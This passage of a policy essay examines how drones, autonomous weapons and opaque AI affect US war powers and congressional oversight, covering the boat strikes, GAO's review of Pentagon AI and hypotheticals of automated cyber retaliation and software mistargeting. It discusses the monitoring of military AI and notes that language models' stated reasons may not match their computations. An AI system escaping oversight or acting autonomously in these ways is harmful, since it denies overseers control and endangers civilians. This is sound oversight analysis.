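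Walsh and Schulzke (2018), in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, connect this worry to a standard theory of bargaining. To illustrate the theory with made-up numbers, suppose two countries are dividing something worth 100 points. Each has an even chance of winning a war, but would suffer losses worth 20 points by fighting, so war is worth 30 to each side (50 minus 20). Both would prefer any deal that gives the first country between 30 and 70. If drones cut the first country's losses to 5, war becomes worth 45 to it, and both would prefer only deals that give it between 45 and 70. Both still prefer some deals to war, so weapons that reduce a country's losses don't cause a war by themselves. But the range of acceptable deals is narrower, so a smaller misjudgment can make the two sides miss it.

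### American deaths and troops on the ground

Public support for the wars in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan fell as casualties rose. The wars were also going badly, so it is hard to say how much of the fall the deaths caused. Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler concluded that a war's aims and its chances of success can matter more to the public than casualties do, and Berinsky's experiment with the Iraq death toll suggests the same.

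Presidents nevertheless act as if deaths matter a great deal. When Iran shot down a $130 million US Navy drone in 2019, Trump stressed that "we had nobody in the drone" and that a crew on board would have made "a big, big difference". Like Johnson's fear of the hawks, fear of casualties can sway a president even if it is exaggerated.

The need to deploy troops is not a fully reliable restraint on a president. Sending an army attracts attention, but legislators then hesitate to cut off money for soldiers in the field, as Truman's critics found during the Korean War. Defunding a drone campaign would not expose them to the charge of abandoning troops. Congress might therefore find it easier to defund than a ground war, if enough members cared about it to try.

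Drones keep Americans out of danger in the air. Walsh and Schulzke point out that an enemy could shoot down the entire American drone force without killing anyone. Drones can also be cheaper. A Predator costs just over $4 million, while a crewed reconnaissance plane with similar abilities costs $17 million. But drones tend to be slow and poorly defended, and they need bases and support crews that an enemy may be able to hit. They therefore save the most lives and money against militant groups that can neither destroy them nor strike back elsewhere. The United States has mostly used armed drones against such groups since 2002, so the drones' record is much weaker evidence about a war with a state that has missiles.

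### Whether drones make force more popular

Walsh and Schulzke ran survey experiments to test whether the public would support more wars if drones saved American lives. Some Americans read about a planned attack in which the United States would use drones, and others read about one in which it would send ground troops. About 300 people read each story, according to TruePublica's *Drones 'lower threshold of lethal force' academic study finds*. Participants then rated their support and estimated how many military casualties the attack would cause. They consistently favored drones over ground forces.

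In an earlier experiment by Walsh, one group read about a raid that would cause about 25 US military casualties, another about a drone strike that was unlikely to succeed, and another about a drone strike that would kill civilians. Participants rated their support on a four-point scale, and civilian deaths may have reduced it the most, according to an account in Lawfare. If that is right, a president can lose support even when no US soldiers die, but only if people learn that the dead were civilians.

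People who read a story in which a president chose drones may also guess that the target is hard to reach or that ground troops would have faced unusual danger. Their answers then reflect the imagined mission as well as the weapon. In 2020, Walsh and a new co-author, McDonald, tried to remove this problem by telling participants that the weather had determined the choice between drones and troops. Support no longer differed between the two. FORRT's *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, an entry in a database of repeated studies, lists this as a failed replication. The label is a little harsh, since McDonald and Walsh deliberately changed the design, but the result weakens the claim that drones themselves make force popular.

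Both sets of experiments also compare drones with ground troops, but presidents have other ways to attack. A crewed bomber or a cruise missile puts few Americans in danger, so replacing it with a drone should change public opinion less than replacing an infantry raid would. Many real drone strikes attract so little attention that most voters never form an opinion of them.

### What happens when an enemy shoots one down

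Drones may make it easier both to enter a confrontation and to keep it small. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The two incidents differed in other ways, so Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, used an experiment to compare responses to the loss of drones and crewed aircraft.

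He recruited national security professionals to play through a crisis in which an enemy shoots down a US military aircraft. He randomly assigned each team to lose either a drone or a crewed aircraft, kept everything else the same, and asked the team to plan a response. Every team that lost a crewed aircraft proposed a retaliatory strike, and none of the teams that lost a drone did, according to Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*. A separate survey experiment on military officers supported the finding.

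Lin-Greenberg's explanation is that losing a machine makes leaders less angry and gives them less reason to think they must weaken the enemy or defend their reputation. A government can also keep the loss quiet more easily, because the enemy has no captured pilot to show on television. Secrecy may calm a crisis, but it also makes Congress less likely to learn about it.

This contrast comes from a war game with only a few teams, whose players don't have to live with the consequences. Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more* (2019) noted that Chinese or Russian officers might also respond differently. In another part of the research, some players chose a crewed bomber over an uncrewed one because it showed "skin in the game", and many teams asked to send both. They evidently thought that risking a crew would make an enemy take them more seriously,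 which gives presidents a reason to keep Americans in danger even when they don't have to.

Lin-Greenberg expects drones to produce more frequent but generally less intense conflicts. Whether that means more or fewer wars depends on how much the number of disputes rises and how much the risk of war in each one falls. Suppose a president sends crewed aircraft into ten disputes, each with a 10 percent chance of growing into a war. On average, one does. If drones make him willing to enter fifty disputes but cut the risk in each to 2 percent, the average is still one war. But he has used force five times as often, and Congress may have had no say in forty more decisions to use it.

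### Libya, 2011

If force that endangers no Americans doesn't count as "hostilities", the 60-day limit in the War Powers Resolution doesn't apply to it, regardless of public opinion.

In March 2011 the United States joined an air campaign to protect Libyan civilians from Muammar Gaddafi's forces. NATO took over command on April 4, and US forces moved to a supporting role. They refueled aircraft and supplied intelligence, but they also attacked air defenses and fired missiles from Predator drones. Congress had not authorized the operation by day 60, May 20, but it continued. President Obama's lawyers disagreed about whether it could legally continue. He sided with Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, over the attorney general, the Department of Defense's general counsel and the Office of Legal Counsel, according to The American Prospect.

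Koh defended the decision before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in June. His testimony, *Libya and War Powers* (Koh, 2011), relied on four features of the operation:

- The mission was narrow, and the United States was supporting a NATO effort that the UN Security Council had authorized.
- No Americans had died, there were no US ground troops, and US forces were not exchanging fire with the enemy.
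- The operation was unlikely to grow into a broader war.
- The United States was using modest force. In Kosovo in 1999 it had supplied two-thirds of the aircraft for a 78-day campaign and delivered more than 23,000 weapons, and its strikes in Libya after April 4 involved a tiny fraction of that.

Koh said that without any one of these features he might have reached a different conclusion. He also relied on a 1975 letter to Congress in which State and Defense Department lawyers said they understood "hostilities" to mean situations in which US units are "actively engaged in exchanges of fire with opposing units of hostile forces". Koh added that the Congress of 1973 was mainly worried about American troops getting stuck in another Vietnam, and that the statute refers to the "introduction" of US forces into hostilities, both of which suggest that the law is about danger to Americans.

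His precedents were weaker because they show only that presidents have long avoided the 60-day deadline, not that they were entitled to. He cited Lebanon, Grenada and Somalia, where earlier administrations hadn't applied the rule even though Americans died in combat.

Most senators on the committee disputed Koh's analysis. Bob Corker, a Republican, called it "narrow" and "cute", according to *Senators, administration clash over Libya operations* (Government Executive, 2011). Louis Fisher, an expert on war powers, testified that approval from the UN or NATO could not replace approval from Congress. The government accepted that US forces had been in an "armed conflict" in Libya, as the Federation of American Scientists noted, but denied that they had been in hostilities. The law professor Robert Chesney judged that Koh struggled with the objection that an armed conflict must involve hostilities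 (*Koh's Written Testimony on the WPR*, 2011).

Koh could cite support from leaders of both parties, including a statement by the Republican House speaker, John Boehner, that Obama had met the law's requirements. But later that month Boehner wrote to Obama that the operation would violate the law unless Congress authorized it or US forces withdrew. The Senate committee later approved a text stating that the operations in Libya, expressly including precision strikes by drones, were hostilities.

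### The boat strikes

On September 2, 2025, the United States began striking boats in the Caribbean, and later the Pacific, killing people it said were smuggling drugs. Trump reported the first strike to Congress two days later, so day 60 fell on November 3. By November 2, US forces had carried out 15 strikes and killed 65 people.

As the deadline approached, T. Elliot Gaiser, the head of the Office of Legal Counsel, told a small group of lawmakers that the strikes were not hostilities. An unnamed senior official argued to reporters that even on the broadest understanding, the law applies to "placing U.S. servicemembers in harm's way", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration argues Caribbean strikes do not meet requirements*. Most of the strikes came from drones launched from ships that were too far away for anyone on the boats to hurt an American.

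The official's argument goes further than Koh's. Koh relied on four features together and called the combination unusual, while the official's argument, at least as reported, depends almost entirely on the safety of Americans. By that reasoning, any campaign of drone or missile strikes against an enemy that can't shoot back would fall outside "hostilities", however long it lasted and however many people it killed.

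Just Security's *Dissecting the Trump Administration's Effort to Circumvent the War Powers Resolution* sets out the opposing reading. In 1973, the House committee said it had replaced "armed conflict" with "hostilities" because the new term was somewhat broader, covering even a confrontation without shooting if there was a clear danger of armed conflict. Congress was also trying to stop Nixon's bombing of Cambodia that year, so it is hard to believe it meant to exempt air strikes. Presidents of both parties have since reported strikes from a safe distance as hostilities, including Clinton's 1998 cruise missile attacks on Afghanistan and Sudan.

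The opposing reading is better, mainly because of the committee's explanation and the Cambodia bombing. The later reports are weaker evidence than they look, because a president's use of the word shows what he thinks it means only when using it could force him to stop. Clinton called the 1998 attack hostilities, but it was over in a day, so the label could not have forced him to end it.

The administration also has a consistency problem. Truthout's *Trump Judicial Nominee at Center of GOP Drama Signed Off on Deadly* reported in November 2026 that, according to members of Congress who have seen the administration's main legal memo on the boat strikes, the memo treats the United States as being in an armed conflict with drug smugglers. Lawyers could reply that "armed conflict" decides which rules govern killing and "hostilities" decides when Congress must vote, so the terms need not match.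 That reading is possible, but it lets the president rely on a state of war to kill people without trial, without needing Congress's permission.

The memo remains classified. In September 2026 Judge Paul Engelmayer rejected several of the government's reasons for withholding it and found that the Department of Defense had treated it as its effective law on the strikes, according to the ACLU's *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale for Keeping Boat Strikes Memo* (2026). The ACLU is one of the groups suing for the memo's release. In late October the judge gave the government 14 days to tell him privately who had consulted the memo and why, and put off deciding whether it should be released (ABC Color's *Un juez de EE.UU. exige aclarar quién accedió al informe* (2026)).

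The boat strikes continued, apart from a two-month pause in the summer of 2026. There had been 70 by September 30, killing at least 234 people, according to Common Dreams' *Federal Judge Rejects Trump's Rationale for Hiding Memo on 'Cold-Blooded Murder'*. Congress passed no resolution to stop them. The 60-day deadline helped turn Susan Collins against the Iran war, but the administration denied that any deadline applied to the boat strikes, and senators were under no pressure from American deaths to insist on one.

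### From remote pilots to autonomous weapons

An autonomous aircraft has no crew on board either, so using one should also save American lives. The war-game result probably also applies when an enemy shoots down one or two autonomous aircraft. It may not apply if the enemy destroys several hundred in a day, because even with no pilots killed, the loss could weaken the military enough for its leaders to want to retaliate.

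The findings on public support are riskier to apply to autonomous weapons. The experiments were about drones with human operators, and people may judge a machine that picks its own targets more harshly, especially after it kills the wrong person. Drones are also precise partly because operators can watch a target for hours before firing. An autonomous weapon's software would have to tell targets from civilians as well as those operators do, or civilian deaths would rise.

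Autonomous aircraft also don't need the crews that remotely piloted drones do. A Predator's crew members are safe from the enemy, but they see what they are doing, and any of them could refuse an unlawful order or tell a senator about it. The number of trained crews limits how many drones can fight at once. If one officer can launch a hundred autonomous aircraft, a president can expand a campaign while involving hardly anyone who might object.

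### A month of strikes, worked through the law

Suppose a president orders 30 days of attacks on a militia's missile sites. Autonomous aircraft launch from a ship far out of the militia's reach and strike ten targets a day, 300 in all, with no American ever in range.

Government lawyers would first ask whether the campaign is a war in the constitutional sense. In 2011, the Office of Legal Counsel looked for a "prolonged and substantial military engagement" that exposed US personnel to "significant risk", according to *Emerging Technology and Presidential War Powers* (Ravert, 2026). Because the campaign puts no personnel at risk, it would almost certainly not count as a war under that test. Whether it involves hostilities depends on whose definition the lawyers use.

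| Source of the definition | What decides | The month-long campaign |
|---|---|---|
| House committee, 1973 | Fighting, or a confrontation with a clear danger of it | Hostilities from the first strike |
| State and Defense lawyers, 1975 | Whether US and enemy units exchange fire | Unclear if the militia shoots only at aircraft without crews |
| Koh, 2011 | Mission, exposure, risk of escalation and means, taken together | Probably hostilities, because the United States leads the campaign and bombs heavily |
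| Unnamed official, 2025 | Whether Americans are in harm's way | Not hostilities |

If the campaign involves hostilities, the president must report it by day 2, and the 60-day limit runs out on day 62, a month after he finishes. A concurrent resolution could take about five weeks, so he would probably finish before Congress could pass one. Even the broadest definition of "hostilities" therefore wouldn't make him stop. It would only require him to tell Congress what he was doing and why, and prevent him from extending a one-month campaign to three months.

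Under the official's definition, the president might not have to report at all. The separate duty to report sending combat-equipped forces abroad might not apply either. The executive branch takes "combat-equipped" to mean forces with weapons that need a crew, such as mortars, which arguably excludes an unmanned aircraft.

Suppose that on day 12 the militia fires a missile at a US base in a neighboring country. Americans are in danger, so even the official's definition seems to apply. If the hostilities begin then, the report is due on day 14 and the limit runs out on day 74. Lawyers could still argue that the limit doesn't apply. Airwars notes that the executive branch has at times claimed that defensive action doesn't count, because the president never "introduced" the forces into hostilities. A president who relied on both arguments could start a conflict and then respond to attacks without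 facing a deadline.

### Cyber operations

Cyber operations fit the statute even less well. Breaking into a computer network involves no exchange of fire in the ordinary sense and doesn't usually require sending troops, so the 1975 definition seems to leave it out. Ravert adds that such operations move faster than Congress can, and that the armed services and intelligence committees both have claims to oversee them, which divides responsibility.

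Automation could make this dangerous. Suppose the software defending a power grid is programmed to disable the computers behind any intrusion. It detects an attack, traces it to a server in a rival country and shuts the server down within seconds. But the attack came from criminals who were only routing it through that server, which also supports the rival's air-defense radar. The rival's commanders see their radar fail, conclude that American bombers are coming and fire on US ships. The president now has to respond to an armed attack. Even if he reports to Congress within 48 hours, the war will have begun without any American deciding to start it.

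The law professor Ashley Deeks has warned of this kind of accident. In her account, as described in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025), autonomous cyber operations could draw states into an unintended armed conflict and leave Congress reacting to it. Deeks proposes requiring the executive branch to notify Congress of certain decisions about AI in national security, similar to the reporting requirement in the War Powers Resolution. Patel replies that such rules assume separate, identifiable actions, while some AI systems may run all day. Congress would have to decide in advance which of these systems' decisions it wanted to hear about.

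Notifying Congress after the strike wouldn't have helped in the power-grid example. Congress could have influenced the outcome only when officials were deciding to let the software strike back without asking anyone. A useful rule would require officials to report that decision to Congress before turning the system on.

### More force, or less deadly force

The main objection to the low-risk argument is that drones may replace deadlier attacks. If a president is going to attack a militant camp anyway, a drone that watches the camp for a day and fires one small missile may kill fewer people than an infantry raid or a heavy bombing. Making drones politically harder to use could then lead to more deaths, including American ones.

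The objection depends on what the president would have done without the drone, and in the boat strikes the alternative seems to have been less deadly. The United States could have stopped the boats, searched them and put the crews on trial. Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "we don't waste our time" taking alleged drug crimes to court. In that case, the low risk to Americans helped lead to killing the crews instead of arresting them. The objection is much stronger for a strike on a well-defended missile base, where the realistic alternative might be a large bombing campaign.

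Presidents can also misjudge how safe a war will be, because an enemy with no American pilots to shoot down can still attack American embassies, bases, merchant ships and allies. The United States fought Iran mostly from the air and sea and still lost service members. If the enemy retaliates, the ordinary political restraints may return, but too late to prevent the war.

Some elites object to low-risk force even when no Americans die. In 2013, Senator Rand Paul held up the confirmation of a CIA director for 13 hours to demand to know whether the president could kill a US citizen on American soil. One of the articles of impeachment against Hegseth concerns the boat strikes, according to Talking Points Memo's *Why This Trump Lame-Duck Judicial Nomination Could be a Self-Own*. Melissa Bert, a retired Coast Guard rear admiral, argues in *Congress Has the Authority to Stop Extrajudicial Killings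 at Sea* (2026) that a united Congress could end the strikes through the annual defense bill.

Such objections depend on evidence about the people the strikes killed, and with no American casualties, the government holds most of that evidence. Tim Kaine has said that the administration's briefings to Congress did not list the presence of drugs on a boat among the criteria for attacking it.

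## Secrecy and unexplained AI outputs as obstacles to oversight

The government makes national security decisions in secret, and it increasingly relies on AI whose outputs even its own officials can't explain. Ashley Deeks calls this problem the double black box. Tim Kaine could ask why drugs weren't among the criteria for attacking a boat, because officials had chosen the criteria and could have explained them. If a model had picked the boats, officials might have had no criteria to explain.

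### What secrecy hides, and what AI adds

Deeks writes in Just Security's *The Double Black Box* that secrecy hindered oversight long before AI. Courts largely defer to the executive branch on secret matters, she writes, and Congress has too few staff and too little expertise to monitor it well. The public sees even less, since it depends on leaks and on whatever the government chooses to release. For the most sensitive covert actions, the law lets a president inform only eight congressional leaders. Even a senator who learns that a secret program is failing may be unable to say so publicly without breaking the rules on classified information.

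AI adds a difficulty that a security clearance doesn't solve. Most current systems are neural networks, programs that turn an input into an output using millions or billions of numbers called weights. An automatic procedure, not a developer, sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting them to reduce the program's errors on training examples. The finished model may recognize missile launchers well even though nobody wrote down what a launcher looks like.

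Deeks's claim that even programmers generally can't access a model's internal processes is slightly misleading, because a developer who holds the weights can read every one of them. But nobody can reliably turn those numbers into a reason that a lawyer or senator could assess. Researchers can sometimes find part of an explanation, but an agency that rents a model from a company may not have the weights.

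According to Patel's account of Deeks's book, government lawyers who are supposed to check the executive branch will struggle to trace the data behind a model, especially if a contractor trained it. Legislators with the same role may not find out how much autonomy a failed weapon had, or whether analysts used AI to produce an important intelligence report, so they may not know which incidents to investigate.

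### One mistaken target, from the software to Congress

Maven, a Department of Defense project that began in 2017, picks out objects in images and video and directs analysts to unusual activity. That description comes from *Artificial Intelligence*, a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

In a hypothetical case, a similar program searches satellite images for missile depots. Most of the depots in its training images had long metal roofs, so the program treats such roofs as strong evidence of missiles. It flags a warehouse with a score of 0.91. An analyst sees trucks outside and adds the building to a target list, and a commander approves a strike. The warehouse holds frozen food, and the strike kills 14 workers.

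| Who | What they can see | What they may not see |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | The image, the flagged building and the score | That the roof produced the score, or what the training images looked like |
| Commander | The target list, the analyst's judgment and an estimate of civilian deaths | How long the analyst looked, or that software found the building |
| Inspector general, who investigates misconduct and waste inside the department | Files, messages, interviews and any records the software kept | Training data held by the contractor, or the original model if an update has replaced it |
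| Congressional committee | A briefing and perhaps the inspector general's report | Anything the briefing leaves out, including the software's part in the strike |

The analyst might read 0.91 as a 91 percent chance that the building holds missiles. That reading is correct only if someone has checked the program's scores on similar images against what was really there. The analyst could still have caught the mistake by watching the workers unload a truck, without knowing anything about the roofs. Each later person depends more on what the previous one passed on. The commander formally makes the decision, but most of what he knows about the warehouse comes from the analyst and the program.

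The inspector general has the best chance of finding the cause. With a saved copy of the model, investigators could alter the roof in the image and see whether the score falls. But they may have no reason to investigate if the military has recorded the dead workers as militants.

An official could even mislead the committee with a true statement. Suppose the program examined 10,000 buildings, 20 of which held missiles. It found 18 of those 20 and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the other 9,980, or about 100 buildings. It classified 9,898 buildings correctly, so the official can truthfully call it 99 percent accurate. Yet only 18 of the 118 buildings it flagged held missiles, so about 85 percent of its warnings were false. To discover this, a legislator would have to know to ask how many of the warnings were correct. Patel questions whether members of Congress and their staffs have the expertise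 to evaluate information about these systems, even if the government provides it.

AI may also help write the documents that Congress receives. Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering, has described loading papers into a model so that it can draft an annual report to Congress in five hours instead of 200, according to ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports*. This could get reports to Congress sooner, and a careful official would check the draft. But after five hours, perhaps nobody would know the subject well enough to answer a committee's questions, as someone who had spent 200 hours on the report would.

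### What a legislator has to know to object

Elites can impose informational costs on a president only if they know what happened and can tell that it went wrong, but they don't always need to know why. If journalists photograph the dead warehouse workers, the president has a political problem even if no one can explain the score. After a visible disaster, secrecy is usually a bigger obstacle than unexplained AI outputs, and it was enough to keep Congress poorly informed about the boat strikes.

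Unexplained outputs matter more when no later event would reveal a mistake. A model might overestimate how many militants a campaign has killed, and the president might continue the campaign because he thinks it is working. Legislators would then be disputing an estimate they can't check, and the officials defending it might not be able to check it either.

Deciding who is to blame also becomes harder. The commander can blame the analyst, and the analyst can blame the software. The contractor can reply that the military used the program on buildings unlike those in its training images. All of them may be partly right. A president can then promise a software update, which sounds like a remedy, without firing anyone or reconsidering the war.

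This could also backfire on the president. Voters may be more disturbed if nobody can explain why the military bombed a food warehouse than if an officer made a mistake. With opaque software, Congress may therefore hear about fewer mistakes, but the ones it does hear about may do the president more damage.

Congress has also reversed some secrecy by requiring the government to review important opinions of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which oversees surveillance in secret, for possible release. The published opinions, though often redacted, showed the public how some surveillance programs worked and whether agencies had obeyed the court. Patel takes this as a sign that the government could reveal more about its use of AI than people assume. But a published opinion helps only if the judges asked the right questions. Deeks expects the court to demand a model's training data and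 error rates, while Patel doubts that it will unless Congress requires those disclosures.

Deeks also considers allies as a check from outside the government. Those that fight alongside the United States will probably see some of its AI tools, and they can refuse to take part in operations that use them. This gives them leverage in a coalition war, but little when a president acts without them.

Better information won't improve oversight if legislators don't want to use it. Deeks notes that both parties regard AI as essential to competing with China, which gives members of Congress little reason to look for faults in it.

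### Human judgment is opaque too

One objection to Deeks is that overseers have never been able to observe a human decision-maker's reasoning directly. Reagan never settled what the Marines in Lebanon were supposed to do, and historians still argue about why Johnson escalated in Vietnam. People also give sincere but mistaken accounts of their own reasons. A colonel's decision to approve a target because it looks suspicious to him may be no easier to explain than a neural network's output.

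Software is easier to examine than a human officer in one way, because testers can repeat a decision as often as they like. They can show a model the same warehouse a thousand times with a different roof each time, which wouldn't work with an officer because he would notice the repetition.

But overseers rarely need a complete account of the colonel's thinking. They can ask him under oath what he knew and what he ignored, compare his answers with other people's, and punish him if he was careless or lied. If he expects those questions, he may take more care. The prospect of a hearing can't deter a model, so overseers have to put pressure on the people who bought, tested or relied on it.

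If ten commands use the same program, all of them have the problem with metal roofs. Ten analysts, by contrast, would probably make different mistakes and might catch some of each other's.

The objection is therefore strongest for repetitive judgments, such as spotting trucks, when testers have thousands of cases with known answers that resemble those in the war in question. It is much weaker for rare judgments, such as how a rival government would respond to a blockade, because there are few past cases to test a model on. It also fails if the colonel's only reason for approving a target is that the software flagged it, because anyone who questions him would still need to know why the software did so.

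### When a log beats a meeting

Another objection is that software can leave better evidence than people do. Accounts of Obama's final meeting on Afghanistan depend on the notes and memories of people who had an interest in how they came across. A targeting program can automatically record every image, score and approval. If an officer approved 40 targets in 12 minutes, the log would show that he spent an average of 18 seconds on each, even if he honestly remembered being much more careful.

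This is a strong objection, but the log has to meet several conditions:

- It must record what the officer saw and did, as well as what the program produced.
- The agency must keep the exact version of the model, or investigators can't repeat the decision after an update.
- Nobody who might look bad should be able to edit or delete the log.
- Investigators must have a right to read it and the skill to understand it.

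Even a perfect log records what a model produced but not why. Language models can write out reasons for their answers, but those reasons may not match the calculations that produced the answers. Good minutes of a meeting can be more useful, because they record which alternatives people considered and who objected. A log also covers only what happens on the system, so if a president decides to attack during a phone call, even a detailed targeting log will not include the decision to go to war.

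Logs will probably help inspectors general more than Congress, because the executive branch can classify them as easily as meeting minutes. Logs also require someone to keep monitoring a system after the military starts using it.

### What the Government Accountability Office found

In the review that describes Maven, GAO also examined whether the department follows its own guidance on "responsible AI". A Senate committee requested the review in 2024, and GAO published it on October 14, 2026. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February. GAO looked at ten of them, including automatic target recognition and agentic AI, which can carry out a series of steps with little supervision.

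The Pentagon's responsible AI guidelines rest on six tenets from a 2021 memo. The tenets stress oversight across the department, verification and real-time monitoring, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said officials understood that the tenets were important, but that they came in a memo, not a department instruction.

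GAO surveyed one official for each of the ten projects. Most reported at least initial steps to follow the tenets, but some answers were less reassuring. Even if GAO had chosen the ten projects at random, ten answers would reveal little about all the department's projects, as the 95 percent confidence intervals in the table's last column show.

| Answer | Officials | Possible share of all projects |
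|---|---|---|
| The team had identified risks in operational use | 6 of 10 | 26 to 88 percent |
| The project's requirements weren't aligned with the tenets | 4 of 10 | 12 to 74 percent |
| The official didn't know if anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65 percent |

The true uncertainty is larger, because the cases GAO selected may not be typical. The survey can't show how common these problems are, whether any of the systems has harmed anyone, or whether the officials' answers were correct. It does show that some people building military AI don't know whether anyone will monitor it. A warehouse strike like the one above would be hard to investigate if nobody monitored the system.

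The answers can also be interpreted in more than one way. A team that has identified risks may be more careful than one that hasn't looked for any. Some projects were at an early stage, when an official could reasonably not know how monitoring would work. The four projects whose requirements didn't match the tenets are harder to excuse, because developers build to the requirements.

The division that is supposed to help these teams had filled only three of its ten authorized positions by February 2026, and officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganization. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April. A council that brings together people working on the subject stopped meeting in late 2024 and didn't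 resume until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department said that during the gap they ran into problems that more collaboration could have eased.

The division belongs to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which is also responsible for developing and deploying AI across the department. Patel points out that agencies' chief AI officers are generally responsible for both promoting AI and making sure it is safe. She suggests separating the two jobs, though she worries that safety staff could then have little influence. At the Department of Defense, promoting AI fairly clearly takes priority. In January 2026, Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment".

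GAO recommended that the office define the council's responsibilities and how often it meets, and that it address the division's staffing needs. The department agreed with both recommendations, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. It hadn't carried out either by October 22, but eight days is too short to hold that against it. The officials' prediction that the posts would stay empty is a better reason to doubt that it will. GAO also asked Congress to consider ordering the department to act on two older recommendations, which were to spell out which offices handle particular kinds of AI collaboration and to set a timeline for identifying its AI workforce.

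GAO's review shows that Congress can learn about military AI without a leak or a disaster, but the report came about two years after the committee requested it. In that time, a president could have started and finished a war using a system that nobody had reviewed.

### The order on contractors

When the department can't explain a model, Congress may have to ask the company that built it. On November 20, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14438, *Protecting the Executive's Privileges and Enhancing Efficiencies in Federal Contracting* (White House, 2026). It requires contractors to immediately tell the White House and the agency they work for when Congress asks about their communications or work with the executive branch. Contractors must also follow instructions to withhold communications that the White House or the agency considers protected by executive privilege, a president's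 power to keep certain information confidential. Agencies must consider penalties for companies that don't comply, including canceling their contracts or barring them from new ones.

The order's stated policy is "preventing and prohibiting uncoordinated disclosures of information pursuant to congressional requests", as quoted in Mayer Brown's *President Trump Orders Federal Contractors To Route Congressional Requests* (2026). According to FedScoop's *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says*, the order's rationale is that officials will stop sharing sensitive information with contractors if they can't count on confidentiality, which would harm government programs. This concern has some merit, because if a company gives Congress a privileged document before the government can object, a later objection won't do much good.

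The timing suggests another purpose. Trump signed the order less than three weeks after Democrats won both chambers, and their incoming committee chairs had named federal contracts as a main target for investigation. Four days earlier, the White House counsel had told agencies to get approval before employees agree to testify. Holland & Knight's *Between A Rock And A Hard Place* (2026) notes that earlier administrations also expected contractors to consult them before answering Congress. The threat of penalties in an executive order is new.

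On paper, the order shouldn't hide most of the evidence about a faulty model, because it covers only privileged communications and not every record of a contract, as National Law Review's *New Executive Order Puts Government Contractors Between the White House and Congress* explains. In August 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that privilege can extend to a president's communications with private advisers. These communications must be confidential, relate to official presidential decisions, and involve or reflect communications with the president or his direct advisers. Training images, test results and error rates would rarely qualify. But a message warning the president's staff that the model confuses food warehouses with missile stores might qualify, and Congress could need that message more than any other document.

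The order will probably do more to delay and discourage answers than to make them legally secret. It sets no time limit for the executive branch to decide what is privileged, and it treats a subpoena and an informal question from committee staff the same way. If staff call an engineer to ask how a program was tested, the White House may learn what they are looking for before they get an answer. Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028* reports that the order reaches tens of thousands of companies by AP's estimate, and roughly 100,000 plus subcontractors by ABC's.

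Contractors must still obey a valid subpoena. Holland & Knight cites a case in which a court upheld a conviction for contempt of Congress and ruled that believing executive privilege applies does not excuse ignoring a subpoena. But the Justice Department, which answers to the president, decides whether to prosecute contempt. A company that depends on military contracts therefore has more to fear in the short run from the White House than from Congress, although a later administration could still prosecute.

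Opponents expect the order to fail in court. Jessica Tillipman, an expert on government contracts at George Washington University, told FedScoop that it was "clearly unconstitutional". The duty to notify the White House looks easier to defend than the threat to punish a company for obeying a subpoena. The order takes effect mainly through agencies' instructions to contractors, and it sets no deadline for the White House budget office to issue guidance, according to Moore & Van Allen's *New Executive Order Requires Federal Contractors to Notify the White House* (2026). Even so, a company may decide to say as little as possible long before a judge rules.

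Contractors' employees can still go to Congress themselves. National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors* explains that the order leaves whistleblower laws in place. One of them protects employees on Department of Defense contracts who tell members of Congress about lawbreaking or a serious danger to public safety. An engineer who knew about the metal roofs could take her concerns to a Senate committee, as long as she followed the rules for classified information. The law wouldn't cover her if she had built the program for the CIA.

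## AI in the decision to use force

An engineer who takes her doubts about a program to a Senate committee usually does so after the military has begun using it. Objections before an attack have to come from people who take part in the decision, such as an analyst who doubts the intelligence or an officer who has to pass on the order to fire. AI can do some of their work, and the people it replaces lose the chance to object.

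Who loses that chance depends on what the AI is for. It may inform leaders deciding whether to go to war, speed up the choice of targets in a war already under way, or act on authority that people gave it in advance. Most research on military AI concerns weapons and targeting. The main exception is a project on decisions to start wars, which Toni Erskine of the Australian National University runs with help from Steven Miller of Harvard. Australia's Department of Defence funds the project (Erskine 2025, *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*). *Computer says, "war"* (Erskine and Miller 2026) introduces the project's latest collection, which contains 13 articles and dates from January 2026.

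### Advice on whether to fight

Erskine and Miller call the direct use of AI in decisions to go to war "imminent and inevitable", though they concede that this forecast is speculative. Intelligence agencies already use AI to collect and analyze information, and contractors working with US special forces have reportedly tested systems that predict enemy attacks. AI companies also promote their models to defense agencies as tools for strategic planning. All this makes it very likely that AI already affects what leaders know about a rival, but it is weaker evidence that leaders will let AI recommend a war.

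Suppose a rival sends 40 ships towards an island and the president asks whether an invasion is coming. Ten analysts study the reports. Six think the ships are on an exercise and four expect an invasion. One of the four points out that the ships are carrying large supplies of blood, which an exercise wouldn't need. She can press the point at a meeting, or take it to a superior if her colleagues dismiss it. A language model with the same reports might put the chance of an invasion at 40 percent. That would match the split among the analysts, but the president wouldn't hear about the blood, and nobody at the meeting would know to mention it. The model could also find the blood in a report that all ten analysts had overlooked. An agency could have both advantages by keeping the analysts and giving them the model, but it would save less money than by replacing them.

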